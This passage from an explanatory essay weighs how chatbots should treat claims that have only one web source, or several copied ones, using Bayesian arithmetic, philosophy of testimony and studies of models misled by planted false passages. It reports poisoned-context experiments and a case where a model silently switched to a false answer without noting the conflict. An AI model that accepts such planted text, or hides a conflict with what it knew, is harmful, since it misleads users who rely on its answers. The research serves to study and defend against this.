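Some pages are obviously suspect, such as a journalist's own website that ranks him first. A defender of the view can also fairly say that readers often know things the model doesn't. Someone who knows the bakery, for example, may remember when it opened. But a false corporate website, like the Texas oil company's, may give readers no obvious reason to doubt it.

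The model can also check more easily than the reader whether a claim has only one source. It can compare all the pages that the search returned, which Amani and colleagues found to be 43 on average for ChatGPT. The reader sees about six links and can't tell whether the other pages supported the claim, contradicted it or covered something else. Adding "according to its own website" would make the sentence about the bakery true, but readers would still not know that the search had found no other source. Under this view, readers therefore have to judge the claim without some of the relevant evidence.

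None of these audits measured how often a cited claim had only one independent source, so they can't show how common the problem is. A system could do well in all of them without ever mentioning that a claim had only one source.

### Documents that somebody has vetted

The case for reporting and citing a document is strongest in a closed collection, such as a company's policies, a hospital's patient handbook or the expert-written archive behind Iceland's EU information service. Someone has already vetted the sources, so Rashkin and colleagues' assumption of a trusted reference is close to true. ALCE has a similar advantage because two of its three question sets draw on Wikipedia rather than the open web.

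A single source is normal in these collections and usually harmless, because a document like the staff handbook defines the company's rules. The main remaining danger is that the model misreads the handbook, an error that citation recall and precision measure. Somebody still has to keep the collection up to date, since an answer that faithfully cites last year's policy would also score perfectly on both measures.

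On the open web, neither the reader nor an editor chose the documents. Seo and colleagues found that differences between providers accounted for 96% of the variation in source suitability among the ten models, and that larger or reasoning models from the same provider usually cited similar types of source. They attribute this mainly to the search systems the providers use. Jin and colleagues' evidence is more mixed, since replacing the search tool Tavily with Gensee raised the source score of a basic DeepSeek model from 70.1 to 76.0 but lowered that of a reasoning model from 75.8 to 74.1.

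If the company's search system largely determines which pages an answer can cite, the argument from clear responsibility is no longer a reason to leave readers to judge the sources. The company should be responsible for the pages it selects as well as for the accuracy of its summaries. An office assistant that searches both the staff handbook and the web would then need two standards. It could state the notice period and simply link to the handbook. But a link would not be enough if someone asked whether a new supplier was reliable and the only evidence was the supplier's own website.

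## How much a second source adds

Arithmetic can settle part of the disagreement between people who count sources and people who weigh them. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence, shows how much one report should raise confidence in a claim and how much a second should add.

The rule is simplest with odds. A claim with a probability of 0.2 has odds of 0.2 divided by 0.8, or 0.25. A report then changes the odds like this:

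> odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the report is if the claim is true than if it is false. The probability of the claim is its odds divided by one plus its odds.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether the council voted to close the town's swimming pool. About one in five such proposals pass, so the prior, the probability before anyone checks a source, is 0.2. An ordinary source, such as a local news site, reports a closure with probability 0.9 if the council voted for it and 0.1 if it did not. A strong source, such as the official minutes, reports one with probability 0.99 and 0.01 respectively.

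| Sources reporting the closure | Likelihood ratio | Odds after | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One news site | 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9 | 0.25 × 9 = 2.25 | 2.25 ÷ 3.25 = 0.69 |
| Two news sites, the second probably a copy | 9 × 1.195 = 10.76 | 0.25 × 10.76 = 2.69 | 2.69 ÷ 3.69 = 0.73 |
| Two independent news sites | 9 × 9 = 81 | 0.25 × 81 = 20.25 | 20.25 ÷ 21.25 = 0.95 |
| The minutes alone | 0.99 ÷ 0.01 = 99 | 0.25 × 99 = 24.75 | 24.75 ÷ 25.75 = 0.96 |

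The figure of 1.195 applies when the second site copies the first with probability 0.8 and otherwise checks independently. Once the first site has reported a closure, the second will also report it with probability 0.8 + (0.2 × 0.9) = 0.98 if the vote happened, and 0.8 + (0.2 × 0.1) = 0.82 if it did not. Dividing 0.98 by 0.82 gives 1.195. A ratio of 1 would mean that the second report added nothing.

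The table gives both camps some support. A second independent site raises the probability from 0.69 to 0.95, which supports Gottschalk's demand for two independent witnesses. Phillips, Hahn and Pilditch found in *Evaluating testimony from multiple witnesses* that people without training consistently underestimate what a corroborating report adds. But the minutes alone give a slightly higher probability than the two sites together, so a rule that only counted sources would withhold the more probable claim.

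Each extra site adds little evidence if it probably copied the first. If every later site copies the first with probability 0.8, it takes nine sites to raise the probability that the claim is true above 0.9.

### When a claim is probable enough to state

Whether to state a claim depends on both its probability and what is at stake. Let *b* be the benefit of stating a true claim and *c* the harm of stating a false one, both compared with saying nothing. If the claim has probability *p*, stating it is worth *pb* − (1 − *p*)*c* on average. This is positive when *p* is greater than *c* ÷ (*b* + *c*).

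If a false report of the closure would do nine times as much harm as a true one would do good, the threshold is 9 ÷ (1 + 9) = 0.9. The model should then withhold the claim if it has found only one news site, or two sites where one probably copied the other. It can state the claim if it has found two independent sites or the minutes. If the harm and the benefit were equal, the threshold would be 0.5 and one news site would be enough. The benefit includes any harm the statement prevents, so a regulator's notice about a contaminated medicine can deserve a low threshold.

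One source can be enough even when the threshold is as high as 0.9. That probability means odds of 9 to 1, and an ordinary source multiplies the odds by 9, so one is enough for any claim that was already more likely than not. This probably covers most street addresses. A claim with a prior probability of 0.01, perhaps that a named councillor took a bribe to close the pool, needs four sources. One ordinary source raises it to 0.08, two independent ones to 0.45, three to 0.88 and four to 0.985. A two-source rule would therefore require an unnecessary second source for such an address and accept the bribe claim at a probability of only 0.45.

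### Claims that start out improbable

The philosopher David Hume argued in *Of Miracles* (1748) that less likely claims need stronger testimony. He distrusted witnesses who were few, were of doubtful character or had a personal stake in what they claimed. His best-known principle is that testimony can establish a miracle only if it would be more miraculous for the testimony to be false.

Hume tested the principle on two imaginary events. He would accept that the whole earth went dark for eight days in January 1600 if authors in every language agreed that it had and travellers brought home the same tradition from everywhere. But if all historians of England agreed that Queen Elizabeth died, lay buried for a month, and then returned to rule for three more years, he would still think somebody had faked her death. He found decay in nature plausible because it resembled many other things, but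 he thought "the knavery and folly of men" a likelier cause of the historians' agreement than a resurrection.

In 1838 the mathematician Charles Babbage replied to Hume that enough independent witnesses can overcome any improbability, provided that each is more likely to tell the truth than not. For example, seven independent reports from sources as good as the local news site are enough to make an event with a prior probability of one in a million more likely than not. Hume's best defence is that the courtiers would not be independent, since one plot could explain all their reports.

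Millican (2025), in *Weighing Up Hume's 'Of Miracles'*, also uses a lottery to explain a mistake in Hume's principle. A newspaper prints the winning number, and a careless clerk gets it wrong one time in a hundred. The chance that any particular ticket wins is far below 1%, so an error is more probable than the win, and on Hume's principle a ticket holder who sees their number in the paper shouldn't believe it. This conclusion is contrary to common sense and mathematically wrong, because an error could produce any of the losing numbers, and only a tiny share of errors would produce this one. A true report that this ticket won is 99 times as probable as a false one, however many tickets there are.

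Millican fixes this by comparing the probability of the event with the probability of a false report *of that very event*. This matters for web pages because people who publish falsehoods seldom choose them at random. The clerk had no reason to prefer one number, but Thomas Germain had a reason to write that he was the champion. Similarly, the Marlow Street bakery's website could have a likelihood ratio of 50 for its prices but barely above 1 for the bakery's age, which the owners might exaggerate. A single grade for the whole website would hide that difference.

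### Why agreement can be strong evidence

In 1946 the American philosopher C. I. Lewis argued, much as Langlois and Seignobos had, that separate errors rarely match. He held that agreement among "relatively unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story" can make the story probable even if each witness deserves little trust.

On one reading, the British philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen went further and claimed that the less probable a story was to begin with, the more confident people should be once independent witnesses agree on it. The philosopher Erik Olsson objected that the opposite holds in the simplest case. The table above is such a case, because a lower prior with the same ratios gives a lower result. But Olsson granted that Cohen's claim contains some truth when the agreement is surprising. Bovens and Hartmann call this "too-odd-not-to-be-true" reasoning in their chapter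 *Testimony* (2003).

Both sides can be right. Suppose every closing date for the pool is equally likely before we check any sources, and then two independent websites give the same date. Each website is right half the time and otherwise picks one of the wrong dates at random.

| Possible dates | Prior probability of each date | After one website | After two that agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
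| 11 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| 101 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.99 |

When there are more possible dates, each one is less probable at the start, but two mistaken websites are also less likely to give the same one. Agreement on a precise detail is therefore better evidence than agreement on a yes-or-no question. This also helps explain why RA-RAG succeeded against bad sources that were wrong at random. The reasoning fails when the date was copied, because two copies would agree on a wrong date however many dates were possible.

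Agreement among independent sources doesn't make a claim more probable if none of their reports would do so alone, given the usual meaning of independence in probability theory. Olsson gives a proof of this in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, against an argument Laurence BonJour made in 1985. BonJour was defending coherentism, the theory that beliefs are justified by how well they fit together, and he argued that if independent witnesses agree closely enough, their story deserves belief even if no single report deserved any. But a report that leaves the probability unchanged has a likelihood ratio of 1, and multiplying by 1 any number of times changes nothing, so ten such pages are no better than one, even if none copied another.

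The result depends on its assumptions. Michael Huemer published an early version of the proof but now rejects its definition of independence (*Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?*). Poston (2021), in *Coherence & Confirmation*, argues that such theorems have a limited bearing on what people should believe. The practical lesson is fairly safe for a model reading web pages, since the sources need only be slightly better than chance. A site that reported a closure 70% of the time when it was true and 60% of the time when it was false would be very unreliable, but its report would still have a likelihood ratio of 1.17.

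In *Solving the Riddle of Coherence*, Bovens and Hartmann (2003) count sources as independent only if each observed the fact it reports, which is stricter than requiring that none copied another. In their murder story, one witness says the killer wore a butler's jacket, another that the weapon was a kitchen knife, and a third that the butler was having an affair with the victim's wife. These reports fit together well, but the fit is no evidence that they are true if the witnesses agreed on a story beforehand, or if all three saw only the jacket and two guessed the rest from it. Similarly, two bloggers might see a locked gate and conclude, without copying each other, that the council has closed the pool, but one misunderstanding could make both wrong.

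A source that misses things is different from one that invents them. If a meeting's minutes never record a vote that did not happen, an entry in them proves the vote, even if the clerk omits half of the real ones. A low rate of false reports makes a positive report convincing, so a sparse but careful website can be better evidence than a comprehensive one.

Even among independent sources of equal quality, reports that fit together better are not always more likely to be true. Bovens and Hartmann, and separately Olsson, proved that no measure of how well reports fit together can guarantee that a better fit means a more probable story. In Bovens and Hartmann's proof, which of two stories is more probable can depend on how reliable the sources are. Claveau and Grenier note that, in Bovens and Hartmann's model, evidence from more varied sources also does not always confirm a claim more strongly.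 In a later model by Claveau, these exceptions arise only when the sources are very likely to be unreliable, as some search results are.

### When greater numbers add nothing

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a layperson should choose between experts who disagree, and whether to side with the majority. His main counterexample to siding with the majority is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. The followers are exactly as reliable as the guru because they hold the same opinions, so a method that gave weight to every reliable person would count them all. But once someone knows the guru's opinion, a follower's agreement is certain whether the opinion is true or false, so it has a likelihood ratio of 1 and adds no evidence.

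A follower that repeats only some of its source's stories also adds nothing if it is as likely to repeat false stories as true ones. Suppose a website republishes 80% of the local news site's stories, picked without regard to truth, and does no reporting of its own. Its report of the closure has a ratio of 0.8 ÷ 0.8 = 1, so the probability stays at 0.69. Goldman calls such a source a "non-discriminating reflector". The probable copy in the first table added a little only because it had a 20% chance of finding out for itself.

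Goldman accepts that an opinion based on someone else's can still add evidence, as when a person listens to an expert's reasons, looks for flaws and then agrees. An editor might likewise phone the council before reprinting the story. If the editor reprints 80% of true stories and 40% of false ones, the reprint has a likelihood ratio of 2 and raises the probability that the story is true from 0.69 to 0.82. The reprint could still be word for word the same as an unchecked copy.

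Goldman concludes that a smaller group can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable and more independent of one another. Even if creationists outnumbered evolutionary scientists, a layperson who knew how each group forms its beliefs would have no reason to side with the creationists. Under Barnett's test for dependence, two people's shared view counts as only one opinion if someone could have predicted with certainty that they would agree.

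The philosopher John Pollock defended counting sources in a comment that Goldman prints in a footnote. He proposes that people may treat factors they know nothing about as irrelevant until they have evidence to the contrary. Without signs of dependence, then, they may assume that sources are independent and count each one as additional evidence. Langlois and Seignobos told historians to assume the opposite. Pollock's default is reasonable for two strangers giving directions in the street, but much harder to defend for news sites and online shops, where copying is common.

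Even a small suspicion of copying limits how much confidence additional agreeing sources can add. In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) showed that a long run of agreeing evidence can lower confidence, because it suggests a flaw in how the evidence arose. In one of their examples, confidence that witnesses had identified the right suspect began to fall after three identifications. The same happens in the swimming pool example if there is a 5% chance that every site copied one original.

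| Sites checked, all reporting the closure | Probability if certainly independent | Probability with a 5% chance of one origin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 0.999 | 0.97 |
| 10 | Over 0.999 | 0.95 |
| 20 | Over 0.999 | 0.89 |

Independent sites would each miss a real closure 10% of the time, so it is suspicious if all 20 report one. A chatbot can seldom use this clue, because a search returns the pages that mention a closure, not those that should have but didn't. Even so, no number of sites could raise the probability of a real closure above about 0.98, because with these figures there is at least a 0.5% chance that every site repeats a false report.

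### Deciding without the numbers

These calculations start from figures that nobody has for most web pages, and fairly small errors in those figures change the decision. If each news site has a 0.3 probability of reporting a closure that never happened, instead of 0.1, its ratio falls from 9 to 3. Two independent sites then give a probability of 0.69, the same as one site gave before.

The result is even more sensitive to copying. With the original ratios and a threshold of 0.9, a second news site justifies stating the claim only if there is less than about a 14% chance that it copied the first. Metales and colleagues linked 18.9% of a large sample of news articles to a near-copy at another outlet, although this figure is not the chance that two particular pages share an origin.

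Defenders of withholding recommend treating pages as copies by default. Under that assumption, the probability of the closure stays at 0.69 however many sites repeat it, and a cautious model leaves it out. The arithmetic supports their suspicion of extra pages better than it supports always requiring two sources, because the number needed depends on the prior and the stakes.

People who prefer grading would look for one strong source. This avoids the problem of copying, but it requires good evidence that the source has a very low rate of false reports. Suppose a source had the chance to repeat 100 false claims and repeated none. Its true rate could still be 3%, since a source with that rate would have a clean record about one time in 20. The ratio would then be 0.99 ÷ 0.03 = 33, and the probability of the closure would reach only 0.89, just short of the threshold.

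The usual kind of track record also reflects how predictable the reported events were. A newspaper's 95% record on council decisions, for example, is a fair guide to its accuracy on the next routine vote but a poor one for an allegation of bribery.

Supporters of labels see the missing figures as another reason to let readers judge the evidence. A label could also change how much harm or good a claim does. If naming the lone news site cut the harm of a false claim from 9 to 1.5 and the benefit of a true one from 1 to 0.8, the threshold would drop to 0.65, and the answer could include the closure. These figures are invented, and the harm falls only if readers notice the label and act on it.

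A model that only reports what a source says and cites it doesn't need to estimate how likely the source is to be right. "The local news site reports that the council voted to close the pool" is almost certainly true if the model has read the page correctly. But someone deciding whether to renew a swimming membership still needs to know how likely it is that the vote happened, and they have to estimate that themselves.

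## Whether models believe a single retrieved passage too readily

Bayes' rule gives the weight that one report deserves, but a language model may give a retrieved passage far more weight than that, or far less. Researchers measure this with a fairly standard experiment:

1. They ask a model a question without any documents. The answer shows its prior knowledge.
2. They take a passage that contains the correct answer and replace that answer with a wrong one, such as a different city or a larger dose.
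3. They put the altered passage in the prompt and ask again.
4. They record whether the new answer follows the passage, repeats the earlier answer or does neither.

A model relies too much on a retrieved passage if it gives up a correct answer for the passage's wrong one, and too little if it keeps a wrong answer when the passage has the right one. Good experiments test for both, because a model that ignored every document would avoid being misled but learn nothing from them.

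### Early results from ClashEval

*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested six models on 1,294 questions about drug doses, news, Olympic records, dates, names and places. Newer models have replaced all six, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest.

| Model | Followed a wrong passage, when its own answer was right | Kept its own wrong answer, when the passage was right |
|---|---|---|
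| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 4.2% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 49.0% | 7.4% |
| Llama-3 | 52.9% | 4.1% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 4.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 5.7% |

In every model, over-reliance on the retrieved passage was at least six times as common as under-reliance. General ability was a poor predictor of resistance to over-reliance, since GPT-4o topped a popular chatbot ranking at the time but resisted less well than Claude Sonnet.

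The models were less likely to accept a passage's answer the further it was from their own. Wu and colleagues multiplied numbers in the passages by factors from 0.1 to 10. In one example, the correct maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine for agitation was 30 mg, and GPT-4o answered 20 mg without a document. It switched to 45 mg when the passage said 45, but kept its answer of 20 mg when the passage said 3 or 300. It also accepted "Sandra Gumulya" as the name of the tennis player Sandy Gumulya, but rejected "Sandy Bubbleyumya". This tendency offers some protection against pages with absurd errors, but little against pages with believable ones, which readers are also unlikely to catch.

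Wu and colleagues also measured a model's confidence by the probability it assigned to the words of its own answer. For each 10-point rise in that probability, the chance of following the passage fell by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject.

Adding four more documents on similar subjects reduced the rate at which GPT-4o followed the false document from 58% to 38%. For Claude Opus, the rate fell only from 29% to 24%, and Opus also followed correct passages less often (78% of the time, down from 90%).

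### Passages that don't contain the answer

A passage can mislead a model without stating anything false. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studied what models do when the retrieved text is relevant but inadequate. It defines a context as sufficient if it contains enough information for a plausible, definite answer. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to tell which country he lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. The definition does not require the text to be true, so Germain's hot-dog page would count as sufficient.

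Three leading models of the time, all since replaced, declined to answer less often once they had documents.

| Model | Declined without documents | Declined with documents |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52.0% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |

Part of this fall is intended, since many of the documents contained the answer. But when they did not, the models tended to give a wrong answer more often than they declined. Joren and colleagues suggest that having any text at all makes a model more confident. Withholding answers whenever the context was insufficient would be a poor fix, because the models still answered 35% to 62% of those questions correctly, often from prior knowledge.

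Instructions to abstain can also fail. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested small Qwen, Phi and Llama models that were allowed to decline. After reading misleading passages, the models still gave 2,350 answers, of which 59.6% repeated the planted answer, 36.2% were wrong in some other way, and 4.3% were correct. These percentages exclude cases where the models declined, so they don't show how often the instruction worked.

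In 2024, most commercial chatbots declined the majority of questions about news and politics, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025). A year later they answered more, and NewsGuard found false information in 35% of their responses to prompts about the news, up from 18%. Some prompts assumed that the false claim was true or tried to get around safeguards, so the rate for ordinary questions was probably lower. *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* (beSpacific) gives failure rates of 10% for Claude and 57% for Inflection's Pi.

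### Do documents outrank prior knowledge?

In *RAG-Stress*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a newer, more detailed version of the standard experiment. They tested 15 systems on three sets of general questions and on medical exam questions in English and Chinese. Seven of the systems were large models that developers access through an online interface, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, which both now have successors. Four were small open models, and four were search agents, models trained by trial and error to look things up. The researchers switched off live search and gave every system fixed passages.

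The researchers edited one statement in one passage so that it supported a particular wrong answer. Their main measure, the misleading rate, is how often the system switched to that wrong answer on questions it had answered correctly without documents.

Each system answered under two instructions. Under the strict one, it was told to treat the documents as "the primary source of truth" and to answer "even if the documents appear mistaken". Under the soft one, it could use the documents but was told to "prefer your own knowledge if the documents conflict with well-known facts". The table shows how often each system was misled, averaged over three positions of the planted answer in the text.

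| System | Trivia, strict | Trivia, soft | Medicine (English), strict | Medicine (English), soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.9% | 5.9% | 18.7% | 8.2% |
| GPT-5.6 | 20.3% | 8.3% | 21.4% | 9.8% |
| Average of seven large models | 21.9% | 9.8% | 24.0% | 11.1% |
| Average of four small open models | 37.0% | 24.5% | 40.3% | 23.4% |
| Average of four search agents | 48.0% | 37.6% | 49.9% | 40.1% |

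The strict instruction raised the rate on both subjects for every system. This is unsurprising because a model that follows a mistaken document under this instruction is doing what it was told. The results under the soft instruction are therefore better evidence of credulity. Even with permission to disagree, GPT-5.6 gave up about one in 12 correct trivia answers and one in 10 correct medical answers.

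The strict figures still matter because developers do write such instructions, as in the *CITECHOICE* prompt. Developers who want a model to report documents faithfully will usually choose wording close to the strict version, and one edited sentence will then mislead the model about twice as often.

The search agents are more worrying because they followed the planted answer more than a third of the time, even under the soft instruction. Training a model to search may teach it to trust what it finds, but the systems also differ in other ways, and Zhou and colleagues caution that their comparison can't isolate the effect of the training.

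The position of the false statement, which anyone writing a web page can choose, also affected how often models were misled. Under the strict instruction, the average misleading rate on trivia was 37.0% when the planted answer came near the end of the text, 31.4% near the beginning and 30.3% in the middle. A closer check on two models confirmed that the end was worst under strict instructions, but did not confirm the order of the other two positions.

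The test required systems to reply with a short phrase and no explanation, so they couldn't point out that the document conflicted with their own knowledge, even though that is often the most useful reply.

#### What the strict instruction gained

Zhou and colleagues also audited two small models on 500 trivia questions to see whether trusting documents more at least helped when the documents were right.

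| Model and instruction | Correct answer replaced by the planted one | Wrong answer corrected by an unedited passage |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, soft | 50.5% | 72.4% |
| Llama-3-8B, strict | 64.5% | 70.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, soft | 54.2% | 72.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, strict | 63.8% | 73.0% |

The strict instruction made both models easier to mislead and did not measurably increase corrections, so the soft instruction looks better for stable facts like these.

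The same two models were misled much less often in the main trivia test, at 26% and 23% under the soft instruction. One possible reason is that the other passages in the audit contained neither the correct answer nor the planted one, so nothing in the prompt contradicted the false statement. If so, a lone false passage is more dangerous than the main results suggest. But the audit also used compressed versions of the models and selected its questions differently, so the comparison is only weak evidence.

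### False claims in the news

In August 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact published a test that was closer to ordinary use. Starting in February, its staff asked ChatGPT 5, Grok 4 and three Gemini models (2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro) a neutral question about each claim just before publishing a fact check of it, then asked again once the fact check was online. Over five months they listed 39 major errors, 33 from before publication and 6 from after.

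Some errors came from trusting bad pages. Asked whether Prince William had challenged the mayor of London over the city's priorities, one Gemini model correctly replied that there were no such reports. It then added that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs, and linked to fake news articles. Most of the other errors concerned pictures and videos, such as an AI-generated image of Earth from the Artemis II mission, so they are weaker evidence of how models treat text.

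Making models ignore new pages would be a mistake, because it could keep out corrections as well as hoaxes. After a fact check of a fake picture of a damaged Ryanair window was published, every model that had called the picture real corrected its answer. On the Artemis image, Grok and one Gemini model used Full Fact's article to reach the right answer, but two other Gemini models still answered that the image was real.

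Full Fact listed errors without saying how many questions it had asked, so the results don't give an error rate. Google objected that the Gemini models were out of date and that Full Fact had reached them through a channel for developers. It said that when it retested the same claims on the Gemini website, the answers consistently debunked them. OpenAI also said the test did not reflect ordinary ChatGPT, and that giving the models links to social media posts instead of the images themselves affected the results. Newer versions of both companies' models are now available.

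Another test that month had more favourable results. NPR and NewsGuard asked chatbots and search engines about false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Huo (2026) reports in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* that the chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than the search engines, though the AI summaries above search results did worse. This is encouraging, but fact-checkers pay attention to state propaganda, so a chatbot that looks up a well-known falsehood will often find a page that contradicts it. Such a page will rarely exist for a false claim about a bakery or a small company.

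Experiments published in late 2026 suggest that recent models can still be misled when the prompt contains nothing to correct the error. *When Context Misleads* (2026) put misleading examples in the prompt and checked whether models' answers matched the examples or reality. GPT-5.6 Sol did best of the leading models tested, but its answers still matched the examples 40.4% of the time and reality 49.6%. Of the Gemini 3.5 Flash answers that matched one or the other, only 13.6% matched reality. In the Qwen3 family, larger models learned better from examples but were also more easily misled by them. Models may treat worked examples more like instructions than they do web pages, so these rates probably overstate the risk from a retrieved article.

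A passage can make a model more willing to accept a false claim that the passage doesn't contain. *Reading Too Much into Context* (2026) gave five models passages on other subjects, then asked them about false and true statements on wind energy. All five models became more willing to accept the false statements, although the passages offered no evidence about them. Acceptance of false statements rose by 14 percentage points more than acceptance of true ones.

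A model may also switch from a correct answer to a false one without giving any sign of it. In *FutureBench* (2026), OpenAI's older model o4-mini correctly named Xavier Becerra as President Biden's choice for health secretary. With a planted answer in the context and a prompt called "Verify", it named Julian Castro instead. The researchers took 31 cases where the model had switched this way and asked it to explain its answer. In 27, it repeated the false answer without mentioning its earlier answer or pointing out a conflict, and some longer replies argued for the false claim. Someone who saw only the final answer would have had no reason to suspect that the model had earlier answered correctly. Because the researchers picked cases where the model had already switched, 27 out of 31 is not a general failure rate.

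### When the passage is right and the model is out of date

A model that relied more on its own knowledge would be less likely to accept these passages, but also less likely to accept accurate news. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) gives the example of football's men's world champions. "Argentina" was the right answer from 2022 until the 2026 final, but not afterwards. A model trained before the final needs to accept a report of the result, even though the report contradicts something it learned well in training.

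RAG-Stress's soft instruction could backfire when facts have changed since training. It tells the model to prefer its own knowledge about "well-known facts", and a model has no direct way to detect that such a fact is out of date. The audit found no downside to this instruction, but it wasn't designed to test facts that had changed. A better rule would separate facts that can change, such as who holds an office, from those that can't, such as where someone was born. For facts that can change, the model should usually prefer a passage newer than its training data.

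Chatbots make this error, or one like it. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes a later project that asked leading chatbots 22 questions every day for ten weeks. None of them repeated the main misinformation behind the sensitive civic questions, but some presented old information as current or missed changes to a policy or figure. Some of these errors may not be cases of under-reliance, because an outdated web page could cause the same mistake as an outdated memory.

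#### Why curing one error can worsen the other

ClashEval includes a correction that helps quantify the trade-off. It compares the model's confidence in its answers with and without the passage, then keeps the answer whose confidence ranks higher. Each error rate in the table is a share of all test cases, half with a wrong passage and half with a right one, so it is half the corresponding rate in the earlier table.

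| Model | Followed a wrong passage: before → after | Kept a wrong answer: before → after | Accuracy: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30.4% → 10.7% | 2.1% → 8.5% | 61.5% → 75.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 31.3% → 11.0% | 2.8% → 14.7% | 53.9% → 70.1% |
| Llama-3 | 26.4% → 11.1% | 2.1% → 18.8% | 50.0% → 64.9% |

Accuracy rose a lot, but mainly because the test contains so many false passages. Wu and colleagues warn that errors are far more common in it than in normal use. GPT-4o knew the answer to about 47% of the questions without help. If 95% of retrieved passages were right, then out of 1,000 questions there would be about 23 where the model was right and the passage wrong, and 506 where the model was wrong and the passage right. At the rates above, the correction would prevent about 9 errors in the first group and cause about 65 in the second. It would reduce total errors only if more than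 about a quarter of the passages were wrong.

This calculation treats all errors as equally harmful and assumes that false passages are as common for questions the model knows as for those it doesn't. A developer of a medical chatbot might accept several outdated answers to avoid one dangerous dose. But becoming harder to fool doesn't necessarily make a model more accurate, and a test that uses only false passages can't show whether it did.

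Models that could better judge when to trust their prior knowledge would ease the trade-off, but their confidence is an unreliable guide. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) added misleading context to 995 questions that a Qwen3 model had answered correctly 30 times out of 30, and its accuracy fell to 33.8%. For example, the model consistently named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, until other supposed AI agents agreed on Jacob Palis.

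Facts held up better when the model also knew related ones. Xu and colleagues asked each model about roughly eight related facts per question, such as other details of a person's career. After one misleading contribution from another agent, Qwen3's accuracy fell by 17.6 points when it knew the related facts best and by 28.8 points when it knew them least. Training that taught facts along with their context made newly learned facts about 30% less fragile. The researchers tested only mid-sized open models, which newer ones have largely overtaken, but checking related facts is a more promising test of knowledge than repeating the same question.

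Models also fact-check disputed claims poorly from memory alone, scoring about 0.1 to 0.3 out of 1 in Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*. Extra reasoning raised scores by 0.06 on average, and web search helped more but inconsistently. So a model that rejected every passage that contradicted its memory would often reject the better source.

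### When the passage is all the model has

Most of these experiments test models on facts they had already learned. RAG-Stress's misleading rate excludes every question that a system could not answer without documents, so its low figures for GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 don't measure how those models treat a claim about the Marlow Street bakery, a new water filter or a local councillor. Claims found in only one source are disproportionately about unfamiliar subjects like these, because the facts a model is likely to have learned are the ones that many documents repeat.

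GPT-4o answered only 8.8% of ClashEval's news questions correctly without the article, and 97.1% with it. Relying almost completely on the article was the right policy because the model had no better source, but the same policy would have led it to repeat false claims if the article had contained them. Instructing a model to prefer its prior knowledge can't help when it has none about the claim, and comparing its confidence with and without the passage would usually favour the passage.

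A model can still apply general knowledge to an unfamiliar subject. It might know that the bakery can't be older than its street, or notice that a filter's claimed performance is physically implausible. These checks work like the models' resistance to a passage that gives a dose ten times too high, and they have the same weakness. They can't settle whether the bakery opened in 1987 or 1994, or rule out a hot-dog contest for journalists, which is odd but not impossible.

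To measure how readily models accept a passage when they couldn't have learned the answer in training, researchers have to use invented people or products. When a model lacks knowledge of a real person or product, a developer can't rely on it to detect that a plausible passage is false. The model has to search for another source and check whether that source got the claim independently.

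## Whether models can tell independent sources from copies

A two-source rule works only if a model can tell independent reports from copies. Usually it must rely on signs of copying such as shared wording, a news agency's credit line or a repeated mistake.

Copying is common enough for these mistakes to matter. Metales and colleagues reported a figure of 18.9% for near-copies in the news, based on 200,000 English-language articles that 6,877 outlets published between 2017 and 2019. Their software broke the first 2,000 characters of each article into overlapping five-word sequences and compared these across outlets. It linked two articles if the sequences they shared made up at least about 60% of all the sequences in the pair. The true share of copied articles is probably higher, because the sample held only about 28% of the archive and so missed many matching articles.

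The researchers then classified 150 of the linked pairs. An AI assistant drafted the labels, and two of the researchers checked some of them blind.

| Reason the articles matched | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Both carried the same news-agency story | 52 |
| The outlets had the same owner and shared content | 40 |
| Both licensed the content, for example from a radio network | 22 |
| Both reproduced the same press release | 8 |
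| One outlet republished the other's article | 1 |
| The software made a mistake | 27 |

All the mistakes came from standard text such as login pages. Ignoring lines that appeared in many articles removed most of these mistakes without changing the 18.9%. The rest of the table shows that simple checks can be unreliable, since a model that looked only for news-agency credits could miss more than half of the 123 real copies.

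### What copies do to a model's verdict

Metales and colleagues tested whether models treat copies as confirmation. They used 80 false claims about invented people, so no model could know the answer from training. A typical claim was "Ta Tasken was born in the city of Lima". Four models read short reports of each claim from invented outlets and answered whether it was true or false. In some versions, the reports came with a note that they were all reprints of one wire story. The table shows how often each model accepted the false claims. All four models now have successors.

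| Reports shown | Llama 3.2 | phi4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three copies from three outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Three copies, with the note | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |
| Ten copies, with the note | 51% | 57% | 20% | 0% |
| Three in different words | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |

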